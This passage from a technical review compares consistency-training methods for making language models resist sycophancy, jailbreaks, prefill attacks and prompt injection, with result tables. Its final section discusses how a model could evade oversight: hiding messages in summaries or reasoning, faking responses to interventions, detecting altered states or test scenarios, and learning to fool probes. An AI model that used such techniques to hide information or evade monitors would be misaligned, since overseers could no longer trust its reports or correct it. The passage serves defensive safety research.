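| The model in training processes the wrapped prompt | The saved answer follows the prompt | No answer follows |
| The program adjusts the weights | "B" becomes more likely | The states move closer to the saved ones |

BCT is close to FixMatch, with a clean prompt in place of the lightly altered image. If $y$ is the saved answer, with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

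$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta\big(y_i \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<i}\big).$$

ACT uses the internal consistency loss, with the initial weights $\theta_0$ for the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(\ell,t)\in C}\big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2.$$

The set $C$ contains every layer and the token positions in the ending that both prompts share, and $t$ refers to matching tokens in the two prompts. Irpan and colleagues also put a stop-gradient on the clean states, although those states are already constants because $\theta_0$ never changes.

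They multiplied the ACT loss by $10^{-4}$, because even small gradients from activations can change a model's behaviour a lot. To save memory, they adjusted only the attention weights in both methods. BCT trains on the whole saved answer, which can be hundreds or thousands of tokens long if the model reasons in writing first, while ACT needs only the prompts.

Both methods train the model to copy what the initial model does with the clean prompt, including its mistakes. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied both methods to models that were already systematically sycophantic, often even in their answers to clean prompts. This usually made the sycophancy worse.

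### Why ACT compares only the shared ending

The program finds matching tokens by starting at the end of both prompts and working backwards until they differ. In the example, the match covers the whole question and the markers that open the model's turn. If the user gives the opinion after the question, only the markers match. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, worked with attacks that rewrite the whole request, which usually left about six matching tokens. The states at those tokens can still influence the answer, because attention collects information from the whole prompt there and the answer starts immediately afterwards. But later tokens can also attend to the opinion directly, and ACT does not constrain the states at the opinion's tokens.

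Irpan and colleagues first tried training on all positions. They report that this led to "divergent behavior" and that training on only the shared ending was more stable, but they don't explain why. The reason may be that an added opinion has no counterpart in the clean prompt. If a program pads the shorter prompt at the front, the words of the opinion line up with padding. Every state starts from its token's embedding, which the researchers left unchanged, so the model would have to turn the states for real words into the states for padding. That could easily damage its ability to read those words elsewhere.

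Leaving out tokens before the opinion loses nothing at the start of training. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the same model has the same states before the opinion in both runs.

This also means that ACT provides no training signal if the misleading text comes after the entire prompt. In a prefill attack, an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from them. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that the states for the prompt are then identical with and without the attack. BCT still works because it trains the predictions that follow the attacker's words.

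### The patching trial behind ACT

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether clean states would make a model less sycophantic. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. As the model processed each wrapped prompt, they replaced its states with those from the clean prompt, stopping when it began its answer.

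| States they overwrote | How often the model avoided sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| All layers | 86% |

They attribute the remaining 14% to factual mistakes, or to the model attending to the user's opinion while it wrote its answer. Developers can't use patching as a defence because it would require a clean version of every user prompt. ACT is meant to teach the model to produce the clean states by itself.

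It isn't entirely clear which positions they patched. They write that they patched every position in the prompt, but their diagram marks only the shared ending, and the results seem to fit the diagram better. Qasim and colleagues proved that overwriting the states at every position of a single layer is enough to give the next token the same probabilities as in the clean run. So if the model gave its choice immediately, patching all positions at layer 20 should have worked about as well as patching them at all layers. Patching only layer 20 could have worked less well if the model wrote some text before choosing, because the new tokens could still get the opinion from the lower layers.

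If the patch covered only the shared ending, the trial is a closer test of what ACT trains. In that case, it shows that clean states in the ending can remove most of the sycophancy, even when the opinion remains earlier in the prompt.

### Matching MLP states or attention patterns

Gautam and colleagues apply the same idea to two other parts of the transformer. They freeze the original weights and train small low-rank corrections to the attention matrices. Switching the corrections off restores the initial model, so one copy of the weights can produce both the clean states and the states being trained.

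MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the values inside each MLP on the clean and wrapped prompts, after the nonlinear step and before the MLP adds its result to the residual stream. The loss is the average cosine distance between the two sets of values, over all layers and shared tokens. The MLPs are frozen, so training can reduce this loss only by changing what attention contributes to their inputs.

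The choice of distance had a large effect. With cosine distance, MLPCT reduced how often Gemma 3 4B followed a misleading suggestion by 87%. With a squared error between states scaled to length 1, the reduction was only 33%. Gautam and colleagues blame the scaling, which removes differences in magnitude. But cosine distance ignores magnitude too, and for two vectors of length 1,

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2-2\cos(a,b).$$

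The two losses therefore rank errors in the same way. A more likely explanation is that the learning rate stayed the same while one loss was numerically much smaller than the other, for instance because the program averaged it over thousands of values.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the weights that each attention head gives to the tokens. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are from their average $M$:

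$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Suppose a head gives all its attention to one token in the clean run and splits it equally between two tokens in the wrapped run. The KL divergence is 0.69 in one direction and infinite in the other, because the clean run gives the second token no weight. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 in either direction. Gautam and colleagues tried seven losses for attention and chose Jensen–Shannon because it stayed small and stable in every layer. As with any comparison of attention patterns, a low loss doesn't mean that attention carries the same information in both runs.

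Another 2026 variant gives up most of the matching. The clean prompt contains no opinion, so a clean answer never mentions one, and BCT therefore also trains the model not to mention it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* instead compares only how often the model does something, such as choosing the user's answer. If $p$ is that rate with the opinion and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it, each response earns the reward

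$$r = -(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response chooses the user's answer and 0 if it doesn't. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the opinion gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The model is free to discuss the opinion in either case. This is an even more lenient standard than the output loss, and it leaves the internal states entirely open.

### What carries over to an inserted summary

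These methods all change the prompt and leave the model's computation intact, so they provide only indirect evidence about models with an inserted component. The fixed target still applies directly, because a trainer can run the initial model without the component, save its later states, and train the model with the component to match them.

If the model's own weights change during training, the trainer also has to keep the model from changing when there is no summary. Shah and colleagues deal with a similar problem by adding a second loss on ordinary prompts,

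$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}},$$

where both runs in the benign term use the same unaltered prompt. This penalises any departure from the initial model's behaviour on such prompts. With a summary, the second term would cover runs without it. That would suit Cunningham's plan to train a model with written notes and later use it without them.

The restriction to the shared ending shouldn't be necessary, because both runs would use the same prompt and every token would have a counterpart. Gautam and colleagues say that matching internal states works well under this condition. Cunningham worried that a model might treat states rebuilt from notes as a separate kind of state, but Fan and colleagues' classifier results suggest that training can make two kinds of state hard to tell apart, at least in image networks.

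The model can match ACT's target by learning to ignore the opinion, because a wrapped prompt like the one in the example still contains the whole question. A summary, however, may leave out information. If it doesn't mention whether the diamond is gone, no change to the later layers can recover that fact from the summary alone. Suppose the diamond is gone in 5% of the cases that a summary fits, and the original state has $d=1$ when the diamond is present and $d=0$ when it is gone. The squared error is then lowest if the model sets $d$ to 0.95 in all of these cases. To reduce the error further, the trainer has to improve the summary.

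The methods also assume that the alteration is irrelevant, so a trainer should use this loss only with unedited summaries. Otherwise, the model would learn to ignore a person's corrections, just as ACT teaches it to ignore a user's wrong opinion.

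## Does matching internal states protect a model better than matching its answers?

Trials comparing ACT with BCT have given conflicting results. In the first, from October 2025, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT was much better against jailbreaks. In trials from 2026, ACT usually did better against attackers that had practised on the defended model, but it failed on some problems that BCT solved almost completely.

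All of these trials measure only a model's answers. They can show whether matching internal states makes the answers more robust, but not whether it preserves knowledge that the model doesn't use in its answers, such as the location of the guarded diamond.

### Sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of questions on school and university subjects. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

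| Model | No training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

ACT was slightly ahead on three models and BCT on two. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by less than three percentage points in every case.

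ACT achieved this without training on any answers, but on Gemma 2 2B it fell well short of the 86% that the researchers had reached by patching in the clean states at every layer. The model apparently learned to produce the clean states only partially, though the patch may also have covered more token positions than ACT does.

Gautam and colleagues found a much wider gap. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when nobody did. On average across five open models, ACT removed 96% of this effect on new questions, while BCT removed only 22%. AttCT, the variant that matches attention patterns, removed 98%, and MLPCT, which matches MLP states, removed 81%.

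This result probably understates what BCT can do. Both groups tested Gemma 3 4B on MMLU questions. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method, kept the best run, and found that BCT helped the model by 12 points. Gautam and colleagues describe a single short run per method and found that BCT had no effect, possibly because it needed more training.

The advantage of matching internal states also nearly disappeared on a different set of sycophancy questions, written by Anthropic. ACT and BCT each lowered the average rate of sycophantic answers from about 90% to about 80%, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. Near-perfect resistance to one kind of cue therefore carried over only weakly to another. ACT did better on four of the five models, but BCT had by far the largest single effect, reducing the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 92% to 46%.

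### Jailbreaks with a fixed set of attacks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained each model on between 830 and 1,330 disguised harmful requests. They then measured how often new attacks succeeded and how often the model answered harmless requests that merely looked harmful. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two test sets for each measure, were as follows:

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
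|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. That fraction is rough because the two sets of harmless requests had only 191 in total.

The choice of runs explains part of the difference. For each method, the researchers kept the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on separate validation data. Some other BCT runs refused fewer harmless requests but also stopped fewer attacks. ACT generally stopped fewer attacks than BCT, but it caused few unnecessary refusals.

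BCT also stopped more attacks than ACT on all four Gemma models. On one of the test sets, the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemma 2 27B fell from 71.3% to 13.5% with ACT and 3.5% with BCT. For Gemma 3 27B, it fell from 76.4% to 56.3% with ACT and 11.0% with BCT. Gemma 3 27B still answered nearly all the harmless requests after BCT, so BCT's better defence didn't always come from refusing more requests in general.

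Training with both losses gave about the same result as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT loss dominated because they gave the ACT loss a very small weight. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether the two losses could complement each other with better balanced weights.

They also checked whether either method achieves the other's goal as a side effect. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the states for clean and wrapped prompts further apart during training, even as the model became less sycophantic. So a model can learn to give the same answer to two prompts while its internal states for them become less alike. ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

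Irpan and colleagues had expected either that training would fail to make the states consistent, or that ACT would be much more effective than BCT because it constrains the computation more directly. They write that they were wrong, and that ACT was at best slightly better. They also consider BCT easier to use, since it doesn't need access to a model's activations.

### Attackers that practise on the defended model

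A model can learn to resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a separate attacker against each defended model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded successful attacks. The attackers targeted five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. BCT trained these models on their reasoning as well as their answers, while ACT trained only internal states that come before the reasoning.

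For the jailbreak defense, each model was trained on about 100 disguised harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The attacker then had up to 40 attempts at each new harmful request. The table shows the share of these new requests for which at least one attempt worked.

| Model | No defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% |
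| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% |

ACT did better than BCT on four models and tied with it on GPT-OSS-20B. With a fixed set of jailbreaks, BCT had been slightly ahead on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning.

ACT reduced general ability more than BCT did. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. BCT's main drawback on Gemini was that the model refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. MMLU doesn't measure this, so some of ACT's robustness here could come from refusing too much.

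The same researchers tested both methods against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model has to process, such as a web page. The clean prompt contains the same text without the instruction. In the table, the fixed attacks come from one of three standard benchmarks, and the trained attacker had eight attempts per text.

| Model | Fixed attacks, ACT | Fixed attacks, BCT | Trained attacker, ACT | Trained attacker, BCT |
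|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.7% | 0.6% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 0.4% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 16.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.6% | 4.4% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

A defence's success against the fixed attacks was a poor predictor of its success against the trained attacker. On Qwen3-8B, both defences were almost perfect against the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker beat one of them 59% of the time and the other 94%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking of the two defences reversed. Neither gave Gemma-4-E4B any real protection against the trained attacker, although both had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks.

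BCT resisted the trained attacker better than ACT on only one model, Phi-4-reasoning, but it also cut that model's accuracy on the benchmark's tasks, with no attack present, from 69.6% to 6.7%. After ACT, accuracy was 66.8%. Shah and colleagues found BCT settings that avoided this damage, but those settings weakened the defence.

ACT's lead on GPT-OSS-20B has a similar weakness. Shah and colleagues also counted the texts for which the model ignored the hidden instruction and completed the user's task in at least one of the eight attempts. The model did this for 68.5% of texts after BCT and 39.8% after ACT, the latter no more than the undefended model. After ACT, the model apparently often did neither the attacker's task nor the user's. On the other four models, ACT did better than BCT on this measure too, though only barely on Gemma-4-E4B.

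The trained attackers weren't the strongest possible. Against the ACT version of GPT-OSS-20B, simple fixed attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 39.3% of the time on average, slightly more often than the trained attacker did with eight attempts. The comparison may also favour ACT, because the researchers adjusted the size and placement of its weight changes for each model but used much the same BCT recipe for all of them.

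### Replacing the model's reasoning

Shah and colleagues also tested replacing a defended model's reasoning with reasoning from its undefended version. They collected jailbreaks that worked on each undefended model, along with the reasoning that led it to comply. They then inserted this reasoning into the defended model and let it write only the final answer.

After ACT, all five models still refused at least 98% of the requests. After BCT, most models often followed the inserted reasoning and complied. Qwen3-8B trained with ACT refused all 82 requests even when the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer.

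They infer that BCT teaches a model to refuse as the conclusion of a safe line of reasoning, so the refusal disappears when the reasoning changes. With ACT, the refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning begins. To test this, they calculated the average change ACT made to the model's internal states just before the reasoning. Subtracting a multiple of this change from the states of the ACT-trained Qwen3-8B reduced its refusals of jailbreaks from 96% to 1%. Adding it to the undefended model's states made it refuse every jailbreak, but also 21% of harmless requests. The effect was this clear only in the two Qwen models, and adding the change made the smaller one refuse 56% of harmless requests.

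This is the best evidence that training internal states can protect a model in a way that training on fixed answers doesn't. It is also somewhat relevant to inserted summaries, because in both cases the model receives a piece of processing it didn't produce. But the aim here was to make the model disregard the inserted text, whereas a model should normally use a person's summary.

### When the clean run has no matching states

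Gautam and colleagues compared the methods on several other problems, including prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. ACT has no training signal for these attacks. Prefills raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points before training, by 50 after ACT and by 0 after BCT.

For Gemma 3 27B, the corresponding figures were 36, 80 and 0. The increase after ACT is odd, because a loss of zero should leave a model unchanged. Rounding errors may have produced tiny differences between the two runs, and common training algorithms can turn such differences into sizeable changes in the weights.

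These failures are compatible with the results of the replaced-reasoning test. Shah and colleagues trained on disguised requests, for which the clean and wrapped states differ, and added the replaced reasoning only after training. ACT can't learn from prefills, but training on another problem may still help against them. Gautam and colleagues saw a weaker benefit of this kind in a different test on Gemma 3 27B, where MLPCT training against sycophancy reduced the effect of prefills from 52 points to 34.

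They also studied what happens when a user rejects every answer. After many neutral messages such as "I don't think that's right, try again", Gemma 3 27B starts to write replies that sound distressed. The table shows how often a judge model rated its reply at the twentieth turn as highly frustrated.

| Training | Everyday requests | Maths puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% |
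| BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% |

Gautam and colleagues say in their summary that matching internal states made the problem slightly worse. The increase on everyday requests was large, but training on ordinary instructions also raised the rate there, so part of the increase may come from any further training. On maths puzzles, the rates at the last turn hardly changed, but the average frustration score over the whole conversation rose from 4.5 out of 10 to between 5.3 and 6.1.

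They attribute the poor result to most of the matched tokens having no counterpart in the clean run. The clean prompt contained only the original question, while the matching covered the question, the model's latest answer and the user's rejection, typically about 600 tokens in all. They add that frustration may depend on a few directions in the model's states, whereas these losses act on every direction at once.

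BCT avoids both difficulties because it gives the model a calm answer to imitate. It also had extra help, since another model rewrote some of those answers to fit the conversation's tone. The internal methods gave the model no example of the desired behaviour.

The side effects of this BCT training are unclear because the paper gives the same figures, 49% before training and 87% after, for both the model's refusal rate on harmful requests and the attack success rate.

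Gautam and colleagues recommend matching internal states when a misleading cue surrounds a prompt and the affected tokens have a clean counterpart. They recommend matching outputs when the problem develops over a whole response. Their results with personas fit this rule less well. In that test, a prompt listed harmless biographical facts about a figure such as a dictator, then asked the model about itself. With 32 facts, an untrained Gemma model adopted the identity of a harmful figure 93% of the time. BCT and MLPCT reduced this rate to zero, AttCT to 49% and ACT to 39%.

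The question appears in both prompts, so it has a clean counterpart, but two of the three internal methods still gave only partial protection. The third, MLPCT, succeeded, but with harmless figures such as scientists it lowered the judge's rating of the model's values from 90 to 60 out of 100, while BCT raised it to 100.

### Are fixed answers the real weakness of BCT?

BCT trains a model on answers that the initial model wrote in advance. The trained model may memorise the form of those answers, and in use it has to continue from its own words, which can be quite different. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this part of the method and still compared only outputs. Their on-policy consistency training (OPCT) works as follows:

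1. The model in training receives the wrapped prompt and writes its own answer, $y$.
2. A frozen copy of the initial model receives the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer.
3. Training reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities.

For token $y_t$, the gap is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid p_{\text{wrapped}},y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid p_{\text{clean}},y_{<t}).$$

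The model in training might begin its answer to a disguised harmful request with "Sure". If it gave that word a probability of 80% and the frozen copy gives it 2%, the gap between their log probabilities is about 3.7, and training then makes "Sure" less likely. The total gap, averaged over the model's own answers, is a KL divergence between the two models' outputs.

On sycophancy, averaged over three models, the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and 8.1% with OPCT. Against attackers trained on each defended model, jailbreaks succeeded at these rates:

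| Model | No defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for BCT, but both give a success rate close to zero against OPCT. The tie on GPT-OSS-20B is misleading because BCT badly damaged that model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after BCT, but only to 88.4% after OPCT.

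Fixed answers may not be the only cause of that damage. When Shah and colleagues used BCT on GPT-OSS-20B with about 100 jailbreaks, its MMLU score fell by only 2.4 points. Their training data included harmless prompts, whereas Han and colleagues describe using only harmful requests. OPCT can also reduce general ability. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the MATH-500 score from 80.8% to 59.2%, about as much as BCT did.

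OPCT is also slower, since the model has to write new answers throughout training. Training the three jailbreak models took about 16 hours in total with OPCT, compared with about 20 minutes with BCT.

Han and colleagues didn't test OPCT against ACT, but two of their models also appear in the jailbreak trials by Shah and colleagues. In those trials, the trained attacker succeeded against ACT 0% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 1% on GPT-OSS-20B, about the same as the 1.2% and 0.0% that Han and colleagues found for OPCT. The comparison is rough because the two groups scored attacks differently, and their results for BCT on Qwen3-8B were 30% and 12%. Still, it suggests that a method that doesn't use internal states can be about as robust as ACT. ACT may therefore have beaten BCT largely because it doesn't train on fixed answers.

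### Why do the results differ so much?

The lack of a clean counterpart explains why ACT can't learn from prefills and probably explains much of the failure on frustration, but it doesn't explain the jailbreak results. ACT worked well for Shah and colleagues with only about six shared tokens, so a short shared ending can't be the whole reason for its weak results on Gemini.

Differences in how hard the researchers trained their models seem a more likely explanation. Irpan and colleagues gave ACT a very small weight, and it did little to stop jailbreaks on Gemini but also caused few unnecessary refusals. Shah and colleagues looked for the largest changes to each model's weights that didn't destabilise it, and trained for up to 70 passes through a small dataset. ACT then stopped far more attacks but reduced general ability more. Nobody has compared the two methods at an equal loss of ability,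 and some of ACT's lead might disappear in such a test.

Reasoning probably matters as well. Irpan and colleagues switched off Gemini's reasoning, so BCT's refusals couldn't depend on it. The test with replaced reasoning suggests that BCT's refusals do depend on reasoning in most reasoning models. But BCT was also vulnerable to a trained attacker on a version of Qwen3-4B that doesn't reason before answering, so reasoning can't be the full explanation.

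The successes of ACT, AttCT and MLPCT on sycophancy shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. Gautam and colleagues compared how each method changed the internal states of Gemma 3 4B. In a middle layer, the three internal methods moved the attention and MLP outputs in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79. BCT moved them in an unrelated direction in that layer and in a partly opposite direction in a deeper one.

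The changed states affect the answers. Gautam and colleagues took questions that the untrained model got wrong and the ACT-trained model got right. Copying a single late-layer state from the ACT-trained model into the untrained one corrected 78% of the answers.

Combining the two kinds of training might help because they change a model in different ways, but there is little evidence on this. Gautam and colleagues found no benefit from combining methods on sycophancy, but both methods in each combination matched internal states. Against prefills, their combination of MLPCT with BCT did no better than BCT alone, which had already reduced the effect to zero. The only run that combined ACT with BCT gave ACT very little weight. A more informative trial would test OPCT with and without an internal consistency loss against trained attackers, to show whether comparing internal states adds any protection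 once the model no longer learns from fixed answers.

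## How could a model pass the test and still mislead?

Even without an attacker, a model or a summary can score well on a consistency loss and still mislead people about what the model is computing. It might hide information in readable text, behave differently when someone intervenes, or consistently repeat a fault it had from the start.

### Hidden messages

A loss that penalizes any reconstruction error can reward a network for hiding information in its output, as Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found with images in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps to train one network to turn a photograph into a map and another to turn the map back into a photograph. The loss penalized maps that didn't look real and rebuilt photographs that didn't match the originals.

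The rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals, including the black dots on a white roof that was plain grey on the map. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, areas that had looked plain showed a faint, fine-grained pattern. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, ruined the reconstruction. Many different photographs fit the same map, so the second network must have used hidden details to rebuild the right one.

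A written summary has the same problem. Suppose a state encodes 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each as +1 or −1 along its own direction, with both values equally likely. If a summary has room for 200 of them, the decoder (the model that turns the text back into a state) can restore those 200, and its best estimate for each of the others is 0. The squared error is 800 out of a total variance of 1,000, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.2.

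Each additional fact that reaches the decoder lowers the error by 1, whether the text states it openly or signals it by using "large" instead of "big". If the trainer requires an FVE of 0.9 and doesn't allow longer text, the other 700 facts can only reach the decoder as hidden messages. An output loss creates less pressure to hide messages, because it rewards only the facts that affect the answer.

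In its review of the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center described a simple and a harder version of this problem. In the simple version, a reporter varies its phrasing, or gives arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, and a second model learns what these choices signal. Contestants proposed removing everything but the meaning from the answers, allowing only a few possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other.

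In the harder version, the reporter gets around these rules by choosing among the many complete and coherent stories that fit the camera footage, and its choice carries the message. For example, it could say anything about the dark side of the moon without contradicting its other answers. People could avoid such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. If the reporter uses its answer about tampering as a signal, it is no longer reporting the truth about tampering.

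The Alignment Research Center thought the simple version was almost always possible. It called the harder version a substantial extra assumption, because computing such a code might take too much work.

### Limits, paraphrases and other decoders

Limiting a summary's length reduces the total information it can carry, but doesn't favour information people can read over information hidden in the wording. For example, a writer who can choose between two synonyms at 100 places in a text can use those choices to encode 100 yes-or-no facts.

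Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalizing the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. If the diamond is safe in 95% of cases, an honest answer has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. An answer that instead signals an unrelated fact that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, so the penalty discourages it. The penalty works only if coded answers are less predictable than honest ones. A reporter could avoid it by falsely reporting one rare event to signal another equally rare one.

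Paraphrasing works better against codes in the wording than against codes in the meaning. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, compared messages hidden in keywords with messages hidden in the pattern of a model's reasoning. The messages in the reasoning pattern survived paraphrasing better for all four models on both sets of questions, and the reasoning still mostly led to the same final answers. When the paraphraser knew which pattern to remove, the share of messages that got through intact was 58 to 72 percentage points lower than with ordinary paraphrasing, but in practice someone would first have to discover the pattern.

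Cunningham's remedy was to have different models continue from each other's notes during training. Models with different starting weights and training data should develop different private conventions, but they all share ordinary English, so the notes would mainly convey their English meaning. Cunningham expected the private conventions to converge eventually, so the remedy would slow the problem but not end it.

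A decoder that takes no part in the training can't converge in this way. Dingeto's test of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) used such a decoder, which greatly reduced the influence of coded claims but did not eliminate it. The remaining influence may come from associations that language models share and human readers lack. If so, changing the decoder wouldn't help, and a trainer would also have to test what people understand from the text.

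### Behaving differently under intervention

One way to check whether a reporter's answers reflect the predictor's knowledge is to change something and see what follows. Abram Demski won an ELK prize for a proposal of this kind, which the Alignment Research Center describes roughly as follows:

1. A person asks the reporter some questions about a situation.
2. The person picks one answer to change, such as "What if the diamond were gone?"
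3. A program finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. The program recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part.
5. The reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

A dishonest reporter could pass the test by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor's state. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter says what a person would believe from the footage. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of an imagined situation and says what a person would believe about that situation.

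Writing "the diamond is gone" into the monitored part is a tiny change, so the search for the smallest change will select it. The reporter's further answers will be plausible because it produces whatever a person would expect. The test never involves the part of the predictor that represents the real diamond.

The Alignment Research Center did not know of a general way to define interventions that avoids this problem. The test would be safer if each answer depended on a known, fixed set of the predictor's variables, but a capable predictor may not store its knowledge that way.

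To fake the response, a system must detect that someone has changed its states, and language models can learn to detect such changes. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether the researchers had added a concept's direction to their states. The best model detected 95.5% of additions for concepts outside its training data, up from 7.9% before training, and raised no false alarms. However, the training worked only for directions similar to those in the training data. In the model the researchers tested on very different directions, the detection rate was 9% or lower.

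Even without such training, models can sometimes tell which of their internal states has been altered. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three ordinary models which of ten tokens had an altered state, or whether none did. The models named the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had selected the concepts, layer and strength that worked best in earlier trials. On unaltered prompts, the models correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time.

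Zou and colleagues could also suppress the reports by resetting the outputs of 32 attention heads in the middle layers to their normal values. The models then answered "none" more often, although the altered state was still there. So asking a model whether it has noticed a change is not a reliable check.

Models can also recognise an ordinary test without mentioning it. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to the scenario being constructed in NLA descriptions of its internal states.

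None of these experiments shows a model faking its response to an intervention. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect added directions became worse at resisting them. When they steered five of these models towards wrong answers, the models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training.

An internal consistency loss offers some protection when a summary is unedited. The reference run contains no summary, so a model that computes differently when it receives one will have a higher loss. If the later states match exactly, they contain no information about whether anything was replaced.

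For an edited summary, the trainer would need a substitute target, such as the average states that Grant and colleagues use. But people can only collect examples to average for thefts they recognise, and the dishonest reporter matters most for the ones they miss.

### Training a model against a measurement

When training also adjusts the model's own weights, the model can change in ways that lower the loss, as Dingeto's small models did. Targets from a frozen copy of the original model penalise such changes, but only in the states that the loss compares.

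If a trainer compares only the last token position, a model could store the diamond's location at an earlier position and retrieve it later through attention. Comparing every layer and position prevents this, but some facts could still be wrong if the match is imperfect. Suppose a state has a squared length of 10,000 and the squared error has fallen to 1% of that, or 100. Reversing a fact from +1 to −1 adds 4 to the squared error, so 25 reversed facts could account for all the remaining error.

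Models can also learn to defeat measurements of their states. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), researchers trained language models to alter their states on cue so that probes would miss a concept the model was processing. A second loss kept the models' outputs close to the originals. The trained models could also evade monitors not used in training.

Penalties on written reasoning have had a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, McCarthy and colleagues penalised models for using certain strings of text in their reasoning. The models learned to replace those strings with other text and kept solving the task in the same way. They also replaced related strings that had never been penalised.

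An internal consistency loss should be harder to evade than either of these measurements. A probe typically reads one direction in a state, while a comparison with a frozen copy covers every direction. *Neural Chameleons* also studies models deliberately trained for evasion, so it shows that evasion is possible but not that ordinary consistency training would cause it. The result does weaken one natural safeguard, checking a trained model with a probe held back from training.

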